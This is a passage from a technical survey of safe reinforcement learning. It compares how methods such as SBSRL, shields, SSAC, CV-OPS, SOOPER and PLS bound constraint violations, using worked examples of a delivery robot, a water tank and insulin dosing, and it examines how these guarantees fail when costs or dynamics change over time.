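where b is a positive term that grows as ζ shrinks. With B = 2 and δ = 0.01, this is about 13,700 even if b is ignored.

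Vignola and colleagues used 30 versions in their Gaussian process experiments, which involved swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. In five runs per task, SBSRL satisfied the limit in every episode and came close to the best reward. A variant that checked only the average prediction violated the limit in both tasks. The main experiments also drew the dynamics separately at each step, a shortcut that the theorem does not cover. A further test compared three ways of sampling:

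| Sampling method | Pendulum reward | Cart-pole reward | Cart-pole violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same versions throughout | −190.3 | −274.8 | 0 |
| New versions each episode | −195.6 | −275.1 | 0.0057 |
| Separate draw at each step | −185.5 | −274.8 | 0 |

The violation is the worst average excess in any episode, averaged over five runs. The limit was 1.5. The published mean and standard deviation are consistent with one unsafe run and four safe ones. The results suggest that far fewer versions than the theorem requires may be enough for these tasks, but five runs are too few to show that the probability of failure is small.

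For larger problems, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with five neural networks. This version has no safety theorem. They tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind a row of tyres. The controller made 60 decisions per second. To provide the necessary prior knowledge, they first trained the model on 25,000 real transitions from a safe but suboptimal policy. SBSRL then learned on the car for 75 episodes with each of three random seeds.

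The car earned more reward than it had under the initial policy, and Vignola and colleagues report that it remained safe throughout. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, with a limit of 15, so the car could still touch the tyres lightly. The variant that used only the average prediction had higher costs. In simulation, the neural network version also stayed within its limits on five tasks, with 25 runs per task.

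The guarantee assumes that the true dynamics are fixed. After each episode, SBSRL trims its sampled versions of the dynamics to fit the confidence bounds from all earlier data. If the car's grip changed, the trimmed versions could exclude the way it now moves.

### Shields

If the designers already have a model of the dynamics, the agent does not have to discover what is safe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) use such a model to compute a shield before learning starts. The shield blocks unsafe actions and leaves every other decision to the agent. The designers write the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what may happen over time.

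The computation treats safety as a game. In each turn, the environment produces any observation the model allows, and the agent chooses an action. A state is winning if the agent can obey the rules forever from there, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions certain to lead to another winning state.

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. Opening it could add 6 litres before the controller can close it again, so the shield forbids opening above 93 litres. It also opens the valve when the level gets too low. The learner can then look for the most energy-efficient way to fill the tank without knowing these rules. The game for this small tank already has 602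 states.

A shield can give the learner a list of permitted actions or replace an unsafe action after the learner chooses it. If the shield replaces actions, the learner may never stop choosing unsafe ones, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

The learner does not need a safe starting policy, because a shield makes even random actions safe, provided the system starts in a winning state. The prior knowledge is in the model, which needs only reliable limits, not exact probabilities. For example, water use can change from day to day as long as the outflow stays between 0 and 1 litre per second.

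But if a plumber installs a pump that delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the room. Any observation that contradicts the model counts as a win for the agent in the game, so the guarantee doesn't apply after that.

### Barrier functions and safety after convergence

Control barrier functions do a similar job for continuous movement. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, discuss them alongside a close relative, the safety index φ, which is zero or negative in acceptable states. A simple index for the delivery robot could be

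φ = 0.5 − D + v,

where D is the distance to the nearest pedestrian in metres and v is the speed in metres per second at which the robot is approaching.

At a distance of 2 m and a speed of 1 m/s, φ is −0.5. At 1 m and the same speed, φ is 0.5, even though the robot is still outside the minimum distance of 0.5 m. An index based on distance alone might react too late for the robot to brake. Each action has to satisfy

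φ(next state) < max(φ(current state) − η, 0),

where η is a small positive number. Once φ is negative it stays negative, and if it is positive it has to fall. If the learner chooses an action that breaks this rule, a safety controller can replace it with the nearest one that obeys it.

The safety controller is the backup, so the learner's policy can be unsafe. But the robot has to start in an acceptable state, and there has to be at least one permitted action in every state it might enter. The controller usually also needs a model of the dynamics that stays accurate. On wet pavement the robot takes longer to stop, so a safety index designed for dry conditions may leave it with no permitted action.

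Ma and colleagues designed safe set actor-critic (SSAC) for problems without such a model. SSAC learns from experience how each action changes φ. It then trains the policy with a Lagrange multiplier that can differ between states.

The index helps because an ordinary collision cost appears only after a collision. Ma and colleagues argue that a policy that stopped colliding would no longer receive any penalty and would lose what it had learned about the danger. Methods that rely on such a cost therefore still produce some violations after convergence. With SSAC, the robot can also learn from near misses, because φ rises before a collision happens.

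Ma and colleagues report that the converged policies had no violations in any of their test environments, which included Safety Gym tasks and simulated driving with a real vehicle controller. Their proof also concerns the policy after convergence. It assumes that the dynamics are deterministic and that a permitted action always exists, so the designer still needs to know enough about the robot to choose a suitable index.

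During training, SSAC cannot reliably block bad actions because its estimate of how φ will change may still be wrong. SBSRL limits expected cost from the first episode but needs a safe starting policy. SSAC needs no such policy and aims for the stricter goal of avoiding every unsafe state, but the robot may hit pedestrians before it learns to avoid them, so it would have to train somewhere else first.

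## Learning when no safe policy is known, and where one can come from

An operator without a safe starting policy can either accept a limited amount of constraint violation while the learner finds a safe policy, or obtain a policy from a simulator, recorded data or a hand-written controller before learning starts. The second option relies on the source being accurate about the policy's cost.

### A safety margin that shrinks

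Liu and colleagues designed OptPess-PrimalDual for a learner that knows the cost c₀ of some strictly safe policy, but not the policy itself. For example, the delivery robot's operator might know that one of three unlabelled driving modes never causes a bump, but not which one. Then c₀ = 0 and τ − c₀ = 0.15.

The algorithm is a Lagrangian method with a tightened limit. In episode t it aims for C(π) + εₜ ≤ τ, where the margin εₜ shrinks roughly as 1/√t. The multiplier follows the rule

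λₜ₊₁ = max(0, λₜ + C̃(πₜ) + εₜ − τ),

where C̃ is an optimistic cost estimate. The learner divides λ by (τ − c₀)H√t before using it as a price on cost, which is why it has to know c₀. The algorithm needs much less computation than OptPess-LP. The √T part of its regret bound is the same.

The bound on violation is constant in T. In the proof, errors in the cost estimates and the growth of λ can each add violation of order √T. The proof also subtracts the sum of the margins εₜ, which is of order √T. Liu and colleagues chose εₜ large enough to cancel the other two terms, so only a constant remains.

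This bound applies to net violation, so later safe episodes can offset earlier unsafe ones, and positive violation could still grow as √T. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm violates the constraint in its initial episodes.

The constant can also be very large, because the proof assumes the worst possible violation until the margin εₜ has fallen to half of τ − c₀. For the three driving modes with δ = 0.01, the margin starts at about 28, although no cost can exceed 1, and takes about 310,000 days to fall to that level, 0.075. The bound on net violation is therefore at least 260,000, which the robot could not exceed in its first 850 years under any policy.

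The actual violation should be much smaller. The wide margin raises λ so quickly that, from the second day, a bump counts for more than 100 times the highest possible daily reward. The robot therefore spends its early days looking for the mode with the lowest cost.

### Searching for a baseline first

CV-OPS, the algorithm of Stradi and colleagues that searches for its own baseline, doesn't need c₀ as an input. It requires only that some strictly safe policy exists. During the search it doesn't use the reward, and it runs two learning algorithms against each other. One picks a policy that reduces a weighted sum of the costs, and the other shifts the weights towards the constraint with the smallest margin below its limit. With a single constraint, the search minimises cost.

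CV-OPS adds up the gap between the threshold and the observed cost over all search episodes. The search ends once this total reaches a required level. That level grows only as √(t ln t), whereas a policy with a positive margin makes the total grow in proportion to t. The new baseline picks one of the search policies uniformly at random for each episode. Its estimated margin is the average observed gap minus an allowance for error, and with high probability this estimate is between ρ/2 and ρ. S-OPS then takes over and satisfies the constraint in every remaining episode.

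The baseline may include policies that are unsafe on their own. If the robot drove fast on 1,000 of 60,000 search days and parked on the others, its baseline would be to drive fast one day in sixty. The expected cost would be only 0.004, but the robot would still occasionally repeat its early mistakes.

With high probability, all positive violation occurs during the search, which lasts at most

(3P + 10H ln(1/δ) + 3D + H)⁴ / ρ⁴

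episodes, where P and D are constants from the regret bounds of the two learning algorithms. If ρ = 0.1, the factor 1/ρ⁴ is 10,000. In a one-step problem with δ = 0.01, the expression in brackets is at least 47 even if P and D are zero, and its fourth power is about 4.9 million. The search could therefore last 49 billion episodes without breaking the bound. The bound on violation is "constant" because it doesn't grow with T, but few learners will ever run for that long.

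Much of this number seems to come from loose bounds in the proof. The proof replaces √(t ln t) with the larger t^(3/4), which gives a fourth power. Stradi and colleagues note that learning algorithms without the logarithm would give a square instead. The limit in this example would then be about 220,000 episodes. The search also stops only when its policies have been well below the threshold on average, so its net violation is zero with high probability, but the bound is calculated as if every search episode could be fully unsafe.

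*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of search. Its algorithm, CSTRL, balances several rewards, such as speed and energy use, according to the operator's preferences. CSTRL needs a baseline policy and that policy's cost, so an extension, CSTRL-US, first estimates both in a search phase and then runs CSTRL. Every policy after the search is safe with high probability, and the total violation is at most H times the number of search episodes.

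The run has to be long enough for the search to finish. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is enough if T is of order

(H⁴|S|²|A| + nH²) / ρ²,

where n is the number of constraints. For ten steps, ten states, four actions, one constraint and ρ = 0.1, this is still 400 million episodes. The better dependence on ρ therefore doesn't make the guarantee practical for a robot that completes one episode a day.

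| Algorithm | Required knowledge | Violation bounded | Dependence on the margin | Factor for a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-PrimalDual | The cost of some strictly safe policy | Net | 1/(τ − c₀)² | 100 |
| CV-OPS | Such a policy exists | Positive | 1/ρ⁴ | 10,000 |
| CSTRL-US | Such a policy exists | Positive | 1/ρ² | 100 |

The factors leave out logarithms and the size of the problem, so they don't predict the actual violation.

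### When the stated cost is wrong

An operator who already has a cautious policy does not need to search for a safe one on a real pavement. For self-driving cars, Li and colleagues suggest a rule-based controller that prioritizes avoiding collisions and enforces strict speed limits. An operator may be confident that such a controller is safe without knowing its exact cost.

CSTRL-UC, a further version of the algorithm, covers this case. It runs the baseline until its average cost is clearly below the threshold, then adds a margin for error to that average. If the robot's baseline is slow driving, this takes about 7,200 days in a 20,000-day run with δ = 0.01, provided the measured average is accurate. The robot stays within the limit during this period only if slow driving is safe, so the algorithm still has to assume a safe baseline.

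An understated cost can cause violations even if the baseline itself is safe. Suppose a simulator gives slow driving a cost of 0.05, but its true cost on the pavement is 0.12. Driving slowly every day would still satisfy the limit of 0.15. S-OPS, however, uses the false figure to decide how often the robot may drive fast:

| Pessimistic cost of driving fast | Probability of driving fast | True expected cost |
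|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.185 |

The robot starts out safe and becomes unsafe as it learns more about driving fast. It stays unsafe because S-OPS takes the baseline's cost as given and never corrects it. An overstated cost does less harm. It shrinks the input margin and slows learning, but if the overstated cost reaches the threshold, the operator can't use the baseline at all.

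### Simulators

Designers can allow for errors in a simulator if they know how large the errors may be. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) assumes a known bound on the gap between the simulated and real dynamics. Its starting policy, called the policy prior, has to satisfy the cost limit under all dynamics within that bound.

The SOOPER algorithm uses the prior policy as a fallback. Before each step, it adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the learner's proposed action and following the prior policy afterwards. If the total is below τ, the learner takes the proposed action. Otherwise, it takes the prior policy's action.

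For example, suppose a robot makes ten decisions a day with τ = 1.5 and has five left. Its pessimistic estimates, leaving out discounting, are 0.30 for a fast decision and 0.08 for a slow one. If it hasn't bumped into anything, driving fast once gives a total of 0.30 + 4 × 0.08 = 0.62, so it may do so. If it has had one bump, the total is 1.62, which exceeds τ, so the prior makes it drive slowly.

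SOOPER trains its policy in a learned model of the environment. A simulated episode ends when the prior policy would take over as the fallback, and the policy being trained receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior would earn from there. This encourages the trained policy to avoid the fallback wherever it can safely earn more. A bonus for actions with uncertain outcomes encourages exploration, so SOOPER doesn't need a separate phase that ignores reward.

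Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER satisfies the constraint in every episode and that its regret is sublinear. They assume that the true dynamics are within the initial bound and that, from every state, the prior policy's expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy. The second assumption is much stronger than having a safe starting policy, because the prior may take over as the fallback in a place it would never have reached by itself, such as the middle of a road, and must keep future cost low from there too.

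Wendl and colleagues trained priors under altered dynamics, then continued learning under the true ones. SOOPER kept its measured costs within the limit throughout learning in all five simulated tasks. It also earned about as much reward as any other method that stayed within the limit, or more. It passed a further test with a prior trained on 2 million recorded transitions.

SOOPER also ran on a real race car, in a task similar to SBSRL's but with a prior from a physics simulator instead of real driving data. Over five random seeds, it roughly doubled the prior's reward while satisfying the cost limit.

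The priors handled the mismatches that Wendl and colleagues tried in these tests, but the tests don't give an operator a way to establish the bound for a new robot. If the real gap is larger than the bound, the prior may be unsafe from the first episode, and SOOPER has no safer policy to fall back on. More data may not solve the problem, even in theory, because the learner keeps only models that fit both the initial bound and all later data. If the initial bound excluded the true dynamics, the learner can never recover them.

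### Recorded data and demonstrations

Offline learning, which trains a policy on recorded data, causes no new violations during training because the learner takes no actions. The finished policy can still violate constraints when it is put to use. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this risk with a method called Provably Lifetime Safe RL (PLS).

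PLS first trains a neural network on recorded episodes. The network takes a target total reward and a target total cost as inputs and imitates the actions that led to such totals in the data. But the totals it achieves often differ from the targets. In some tasks its cost was above the target, and in others it was far below.

PLS therefore adjusts the two targets on the real system. It starts with one pair of targets known to be safe, measures the actual reward and cost, and uses Gaussian processes to predict the results for nearby pairs. It gradually adds pairs that it can certify as safe, as SafeMDP does with its seed, and then looks for the pair with the highest reward. PLS needs far fewer real episodes than an algorithm that learns a whole policy online, because it has only two numbers to adjust.

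Wachi and colleagues tested PLS on nine simulated movement tasks, with five runs per task. It was the only one of seven methods whose average cost met the limit in every task. The most useful comparison is with the constrained decision transformer, or CDT, which PLS uses for its offline training. CDT on its own simply sets the target cost to the limit, and it exceeded the limit in two tasks:

| Task | CDT cost / limit | PLS cost / limit | CDT reward | PLS reward |
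|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant-Circle | 2.23 | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Drone-Circle | 1.12 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Adjusting the targets made both policies safe and reduced their reward only slightly. Another method, CPQ, exceeded the limit in only one of the nine tasks, but its reward was close to zero or negative in five of them.

Because PLS measures costs on the real system, it can correct for misleading data after the first deployment. Wachi and colleagues still have to assume that the first pair of targets is safe. They consider this a mild requirement, since an operator can choose low targets. But their measurements show that the actual cost can exceed the target, so even a low target needs evidence that it is safe. They also acknowledge that a few unsafe deployments may occur, partly because the Gaussian process may be inaccurate.

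In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) train a neural network on demonstrations to recognise safe states. The agent then explores within this learned safe set. The data must include both successful runs and deliberate violations so that the network can learn the boundary between safe and unsafe states. For the delivery robot, someone would have to stage or simulate collisions.

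The experiments used camera images in three simulated navigation tasks. In the simplest, the agent had to steer around a block by controlling its speed, and it earned no reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations. With too little data, the agent often failed to reach the goal. Each failure shrank the learned safe set, until the agent predicted that every move would be unsafe and stayed at the start.

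Quessy and colleagues address this with "optimistic forgetting", which removes the latest 25 episodes from the training data if their return is too low. With this method, the agent needed only 25 demonstrations for the simplest task. With 125, it also learned to steer around the block by controlling its acceleration, which it had not managed reliably before with any amount of data. But these results measure reward, and the discarded episodes may contain evidence of real danger.

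The learned safe set has no formal guarantee. If a hazard is missing from the demonstrations, the network may classify it as safe, and the agent may discover the mistake only by entering the hazard. Quessy and colleagues also propose collecting the data automatically, with an agent that practises varied behaviours without a task reward. This avoids designing a controller, but the agent still has to violate the constraints somewhere.

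### Hand-written controllers as guides

A safe policy can also limit what another policy may learn. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) aim to keep the agent entirely out of unsafe states during training. They start with a safe policy, called the behaviour policy, which may earn little reward but must vary its actions enough to explore the safe region. It may come from a hand-written controller or from a dataset without unsafe transitions.

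The learner first estimates the long-term value Q(s, a) of each action, while a penalty keeps it close to the guide. With a finite set of actions, the final policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

π_b(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / ν),

where π_b is the guide and ν controls how closely the policy follows it. An action that the guide never takes keeps a probability of zero. If the guide parks on half of all days and drives slowly on the other half, a policy with ν = 0.1 drives slowly on 88% of days and never drives fast. If the guide can never reach an unsafe state, the new policy can't either, because it only changes how often it takes the guide's actions.

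Lim and colleagues call the guide's safety a "primarily conceptual" assumption and accept a small probability of unsafe states in practice. For complex tasks, they train a neural network to imitate a controller and add random noise, so the guide may take actions that the original controller would have avoided. A guide trained on safe data can also make unsafe choices, so they use that version only for offline training and don't let it collect new data.

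Small errors in the guide can become large ones in the learned policy. Suppose noise makes the robot's guide drive fast on 1% of days and slowly on the rest. The guide's expected cost is 0.052, well below the limit. If the rewards don't reflect the danger, the formula with ν = 0.1 produces a policy that drives fast on 92% of days, with an expected cost of 0.23. An operator who tested only the guide's average cost would not notice the problem until the learned policy was in use.

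## What fails when rewards, costs or dynamics change

A robot whose starting policy was carefully tested can still become unsafe if the streets change after the test. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) notes that most safe learning methods assume a stationary environment. It is not always clear how well the original constraints hold during and after a shift. The methods differ in where they rely on stationarity, so the same change can make one learner dangerous and another too cautious.

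### Kinds of change

Rewards, costs, thresholds and transitions can change from one episode to the next. If the policy stays the same, changed rewards affect only performance, because a policy's expected cost depends only on costs and transitions.

A change in transitions can be hard to notice, because each action may look as safe as before. Suppose the robot turns into an alley with probability 0.5, drives fast there with probability 0.4, and causes a bump half the time when it drives fast there. This adds 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10 to its expected cost. If a diversion sends the robot into the alley on 80% of days, the contribution rises to 0.16, which exceeds the limit of 0.15 even though the alley is no more dangerous and the robot drives as before.

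Thresholds are easier to handle because people set them. *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (Ding and Lavaei, 2023) allows a different threshold in every episode but assumes that the agent knows it. If the city lowers τ to 0.10, the robot can recalculate its mixture the same morning, but nobody tells it when the chance of a bump changes.

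Change can also be abrupt, as when roadworks begin, or gradual, as when crowds grow over years. *NS-Gym* (2025), a simulation framework for changing environments, separates a single change from continuous change and tests each with and without telling the agent. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) focuses on the rate of change, because the agent may violate safety constraints whenever the environment changes faster than the agent can adapt.

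Finally, outside factors, the agent itself, or both may cause the change. Tomashevskiy calls these cases passive, active and hybrid non-stationarity. For instance, fast driving might wear down the robot's brakes and raise the cost of both speeds. The episodic model cannot represent this, because it assumes that earlier episodes don't affect later ones. The designers could add brake wear to the state, but each episode would then have to cover the full life of the brakes.

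### Old data in the average

Algorithms with pessimistic cost estimates treat all past measurements of an action as measurements of the same quantity. Suppose the delivery robot uses the S-OPS mixing rule, with slow driving as its baseline and fast driving as the new policy. It has 1,000 samples of fast driving with an average cost of 0.25. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages, gives a 95% interval with a half-width of

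√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 1,000)) = 0.043.

The pessimistic cost is therefore 0.293, and the robot drives fast with probability 0.10/(0.293 − 0.05) = 0.41. Its true expected cost is 0.13.

Now the cost of driving fast jumps to 0.45. The expected cost rises at once to 0.59 × 0.05 + 0.41 × 0.45 = 0.21, well above the limit. No estimation method could prevent this first violation, because the robot has no data from the new conditions yet. How long the violation lasts depends on how much old data the robot keeps. The table compares an average over all samples with one over the last 200. The figures are illustrative and assume that the average of each batch of samples equals its true mean.

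| | All samples | Last 200 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Half-width before the jump | 0.043 | 0.096 |
| Probability of driving fast before the jump | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Expected cost just after the jump | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Further fast samples until the average reaches 0.40 | 3,000 | 150 |
| Further fast samples until the policy is safe again | about 20,700 | about 100 |
| Total positive violation | about 300 | about 5 |

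The mixing rule keeps the robot within the limit only if the pessimistic cost is at least the true cost, which is now 0.45. With the full average, the interval keeps shrinking while the average lags behind the true cost. After 3,000 further samples, the robot estimates the cost at 0.40 ± 0.02, an interval that excludes the true value. Since the robot drives fast on only about a quarter to two fifths of days, it takes more than 200 years to become safe again, compared with about one year for the 200-sample window.

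When nothing changes, the window lowers reward by about 0.05 per day because its wider interval makes the robot drive fast less often. Methods for changing environments have to choose how much old data to forget. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs* (Wei, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) notes that old samples become less useful as the system changes.

Averaging all the samples also fails when the cost changes gradually. If the cost of driving fast rises steadily from 0.25 to 0.45 over 2,000 fast days, the average over those days is 0.35 with a half-width of 0.03, so even the pessimistic estimate of 0.38 is too low. A full average lags behind a steady rise by half of the total change, however slow the rise is. The 200-sample window lags by only 0.01, which is well within its half-width.

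A change in the baseline is worse. If the cost of slow driving rises to 0.20 while that of fast driving stays at 0.25, no mixture of the two is safe, and the robot would have to park. S-OPS keeps using the recorded cost of 0.05. OptPess-LP measures the baseline, but its rule is to run the baseline once the pessimistic cost of slow driving is above the halfway point of 0.10, so evidence that slow driving has become dangerous makes the robot drive slowly every day.

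The proofs don't cover changes in rewards, costs or dynamics. Ding and Lavaei note that earlier bounds on violation, including those of Liu and colleagues, depend strongly on the dynamics and rewards being the same in every episode.

### A price set for earlier conditions

A Lagrangian learner's multiplier λ depends on the costs it has incurred in the past. If its cost estimates are again accurate, only λ can lag. The robot switches from fast to slow driving when λ rises above the ratio of the extra reward to the extra cost of driving fast. If fast driving has a cost of 0.45, this ratio is 0.70/0.40 = 1.75, and λ hovers around it.

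Now the pavement gets wider, which makes the streets safer and lowers the cost of driving fast to 0.25. The switching value doubles to 0.70/0.20 = 3.5. With a step size of 0.1, each fast day raises λ by only 0.01, so the robot drives fast for about 175 days in a row and breaks the limit on each of them. It can expect about 44 bumps in that time, while the limit allows 26.

The opposite change, a rise in cost from 0.25 to 0.45, does less harm. λ starts at 3.5, twice the new switching value, so the robot drives slowly for about 175 days while λ falls. It loses reward but stays within the limit. In these illustrations, the mixing rule fails when driving fast becomes more dangerous, whereas the Lagrangian robot fails when it becomes less dangerous.

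Lagrangian learners are also an exception to the rule that changed rewards affect only performance. If the reward for driving fast rises from 0.60 to 0.90 while its cost stays at 0.25, the switching value rises from 2.0 to 3.5, and about 150 days of violations follow. No fixed policy has become less safe, but the learner has changed its policy because the old multiplier is now too low to keep it from driving fast. Changing the threshold does not change the switching value.

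Updating the multiplier faster would shorten these periods, but Stooke and colleagues observe that convergence proofs have relied on updating it more slowly than the policy. They note that these slow updates can allow many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. Triple-Q, the algorithm in *A Provably-Efficient Model-Free Algorithm for Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021), keeps its version of the multiplier fixed during each block of episodes. It achieves zero net violation if the problem is stationary and the run is long enough.

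Wei and colleagues tested Triple-Q in a small grid world that changed gradually. The agent had to reach a destination while hitting obstacles at most five times per episode. The costs and the chance of a random move each shifted by a total of about 0.1 over the run. Triple-Q exceeded the obstacle limit on average over ten trials. This is limited evidence about drift, because they don't report how Triple-Q performed in the same grid without change.

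### An induction that loses its premise

Methods that move from one safe policy to the next rely on the current policy being safe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which builds on safe gradient flow, does this too. Its bound on violation holds throughout training if the initial policy is safe. If not, the violation decays to the level of the bound. A change in costs during training can make a safe policy unsafe, which puts the learner in the second case.

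Suppose the robot has reached the fair-coin policy, with an expected cost of 0.15, when the cost of driving fast jumps to 0.45. The policy's expected cost rises to 0.25. If each update can change the chance of driving fast by at most 0.1, the next two policies have expected costs of 0.21 and 0.17, and only the third update can produce a safe policy. At 100 days per policy, the positive violation is 18. This calculation also assumes that the learner discards its old estimates immediately and has a rule for recovering from an unsafe policy, which a pure log-barrier method lacks.

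One response is to require safety under a whole set of possible dynamics. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (2024) adapts constrained policy updates to do this, projecting each new policy back towards those that satisfy the constraint under all the dynamics in that set. This protects against changes the designers anticipated, but it can make the policy more cautious than the actual conditions require.

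*Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) tested methods on balancing a pole on a cart, with dynamics that deviated slightly from those in training. An ordinary constrained method, which ignored such deviations, had a cost of 295 against a limit of 200. Robust CRPO, which had trained for them, still slightly exceeded the limit, with a cost of 213.

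### Safe sets that should shrink

*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (2023) points out that SafeOpt and its relatives assume a safe decision remains safe. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption on a problem with two settings, where the safe region is a disc that moves back and forth every 50 steps. The starting point is well inside the disc at first. According to the paper's formula, it then lies outside the disc for 15 of every 50 steps, but SafeOpt always counts it as safe.

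Another simulation modelled a station with three gas compressors, where demand and wear changed over time. The paper's algorithm, which shrinks the safe set to allow for change, classified 73.9% fewer unsafe settings as safe than SafeOpt did. It also covered 40.0% less of the region that was safe, and its regret was 74.9% higher. The first two figures are based on the settings each algorithm classified as safe, not the ones it tried.

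For the robot on the pavement of eight squares, each safety certificate would hold only for a limited time. Suppose the pavement can narrow by at most 0.1 m a month and the robot needs a width of at least 1.0 m. Square 5 has a lower bound of 1.1 m, so it is certain to be safe for only one month after the measurement, while square 1 is certain to be safe for four. The robot also needs a safe route back. If square 3 becomes too narrow while the robot is on square 5, the robot is safe where it is but cannot return safely.

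Shields and backup controllers rely on assumptions built into a model. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints*, Tomashevskiy (2026) warns that reactive shields can become obsolete or intervene too late. For example, the water-tank shield would become obsolete if the pump became stronger.

### Eight trained methods on new patients

In the largest of these experiments, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) used eight safe learning methods to train policies that recommend insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. They trained each method on one patient for each combination of age group and type of diabetes or treatment. They then tested the policies on patients with different physiology, without further training.

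They measured the share of time that blood glucose stayed between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and a risk index that penalises low glucose more heavily. The targets were more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5. The table includes CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, and the methods with the largest and smallest drops in time in range:

| Method | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk, training patient | Risk, new patients |
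|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.1 | 5.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.5 | 6.3 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.8 | 6.6 |

Seven of the eight methods met both targets on average for the training patients, but neither target for the new ones. The eighth performed badly on both groups. Enforcing the constraint in training did not protect the new patients, whether the method used a trust region or a Lagrangian.

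The dynamics here differ between patients rather than over time, but for a policy that is no longer being trained, a new patient is equivalent to an abrupt, unannounced change in the dynamics. The test is severe because the policy was trained on a single patient. Kwon and colleagues also trained on one-day episodes and tested over seven days, which may account for part of the drop.

Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that predicts each patient's glucose from recent data. For people with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, it raised CPO's time in range by 13.5 percentage points, to 95%. Its guarantee depends on accurate predictions. The shield searches for actions that keep predicted glucose above 80 mg/dL, so an error of up to 10 mg/dL still leaves the patient above the clinical limit of 70. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate the predictions.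 The guarantee also covers only the actions the shield permits, but the shield still leaves a small probability of choosing risky ones.

### How long a starting policy stays safe

Calling a starting policy safe is therefore a claim about a particular period. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the assumption that constraints stay valid after deployment as a key limitation of existing approaches. If an operator knows a bound on the rate of change, they can calculate how long the policy will stay safe. For example, if the cost of each speed can rise by at most 0.001 a week, slow driving, which starts 0.10 below the limit, stays within it for 100 weeks.

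But the learner uses up the same margin on exploration. Once the robot has learned the cost of driving fast, the mixing rule brings its expected cost to exactly 0.15, so any rise puts it over the limit. The operator could reserve half the margin by giving the algorithm a threshold of 0.10. The robot would then drive fast on 25% of days instead of 50%, earn a reward of 0.375 a day instead of 0.55, and stay within the real limit for 50 weeks without new measurements. If nobody can bound the rate of change, the operator's test establishes the cost of slow driving only for the days of the test.

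## Guarantees when the total change is bounded

An operator who can limit the environment's total change can recover some weaker guarantees. The algorithms for this setting forget old data or widen their error margins to allow for change. Their bounds on regret and constraint violation grow with the total change, and most of these bounds still permit many unsafe episodes.

### Variation budgets and a moving benchmark

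Let cₜ,ₕ(s, a) be the mean cost of action a in state s at step h of episode t. Wei and colleagues measure the change in costs as

B_c = Σₜ Σₕ max |cₜ₊₁,ₕ(s, a) − cₜ,ₕ(s, a)|,

where the maximum is over all states and actions. They define B_r for rewards in the same way. For transitions, B_P adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the next state. The variation budget B is the sum of all three, or an upper limit on it.

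If the cost of driving the delivery robot fast rises from 0.25 to 0.45, B_c is 0.20, whether the rise happens overnight or steadily over ten years. But if the cost alternates between rising by 0.01 one day and falling by 0.01 the next, B_c reaches about 10 after 1,000 days, although the cost is never more than 0.01 from where it started.

The best policy can change along with the environment. At a fast-driving cost of 0.25, it is the fair coin between slow and fast, which earns 0.55 a day. At 0.45, it drives fast on only 25% of days and earns 0.375. Dynamic regret therefore uses a separate benchmark for each episode:

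dynamic regret = Σₜ [ Rₜ(πₜ*) − Rₜ(πₜ) ],

where πₜ* is the best policy that satisfies the constraint in episode t. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same pair of definitions for problems without constraints. Some limit on change is necessary, since *Bandits in Flux* (2026) notes that worst-case bounds on dynamic regret are otherwise infeasible.

Ding and Lavaei add another quantity, B*, the total change in the best policy's action probabilities. A tiny change in reward can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal actions, so B* can be large when B is small. B* can also be small when B is large, for example if all rewards rise by the same amount.

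### Stale data or too little data

A learner can forget old data in two simple ways. With restarts, it discards all its data at fixed intervals. With a sliding window, it keeps only the last W samples. Either way, a longer memory gives the learner more data, but more of that data is out of date.

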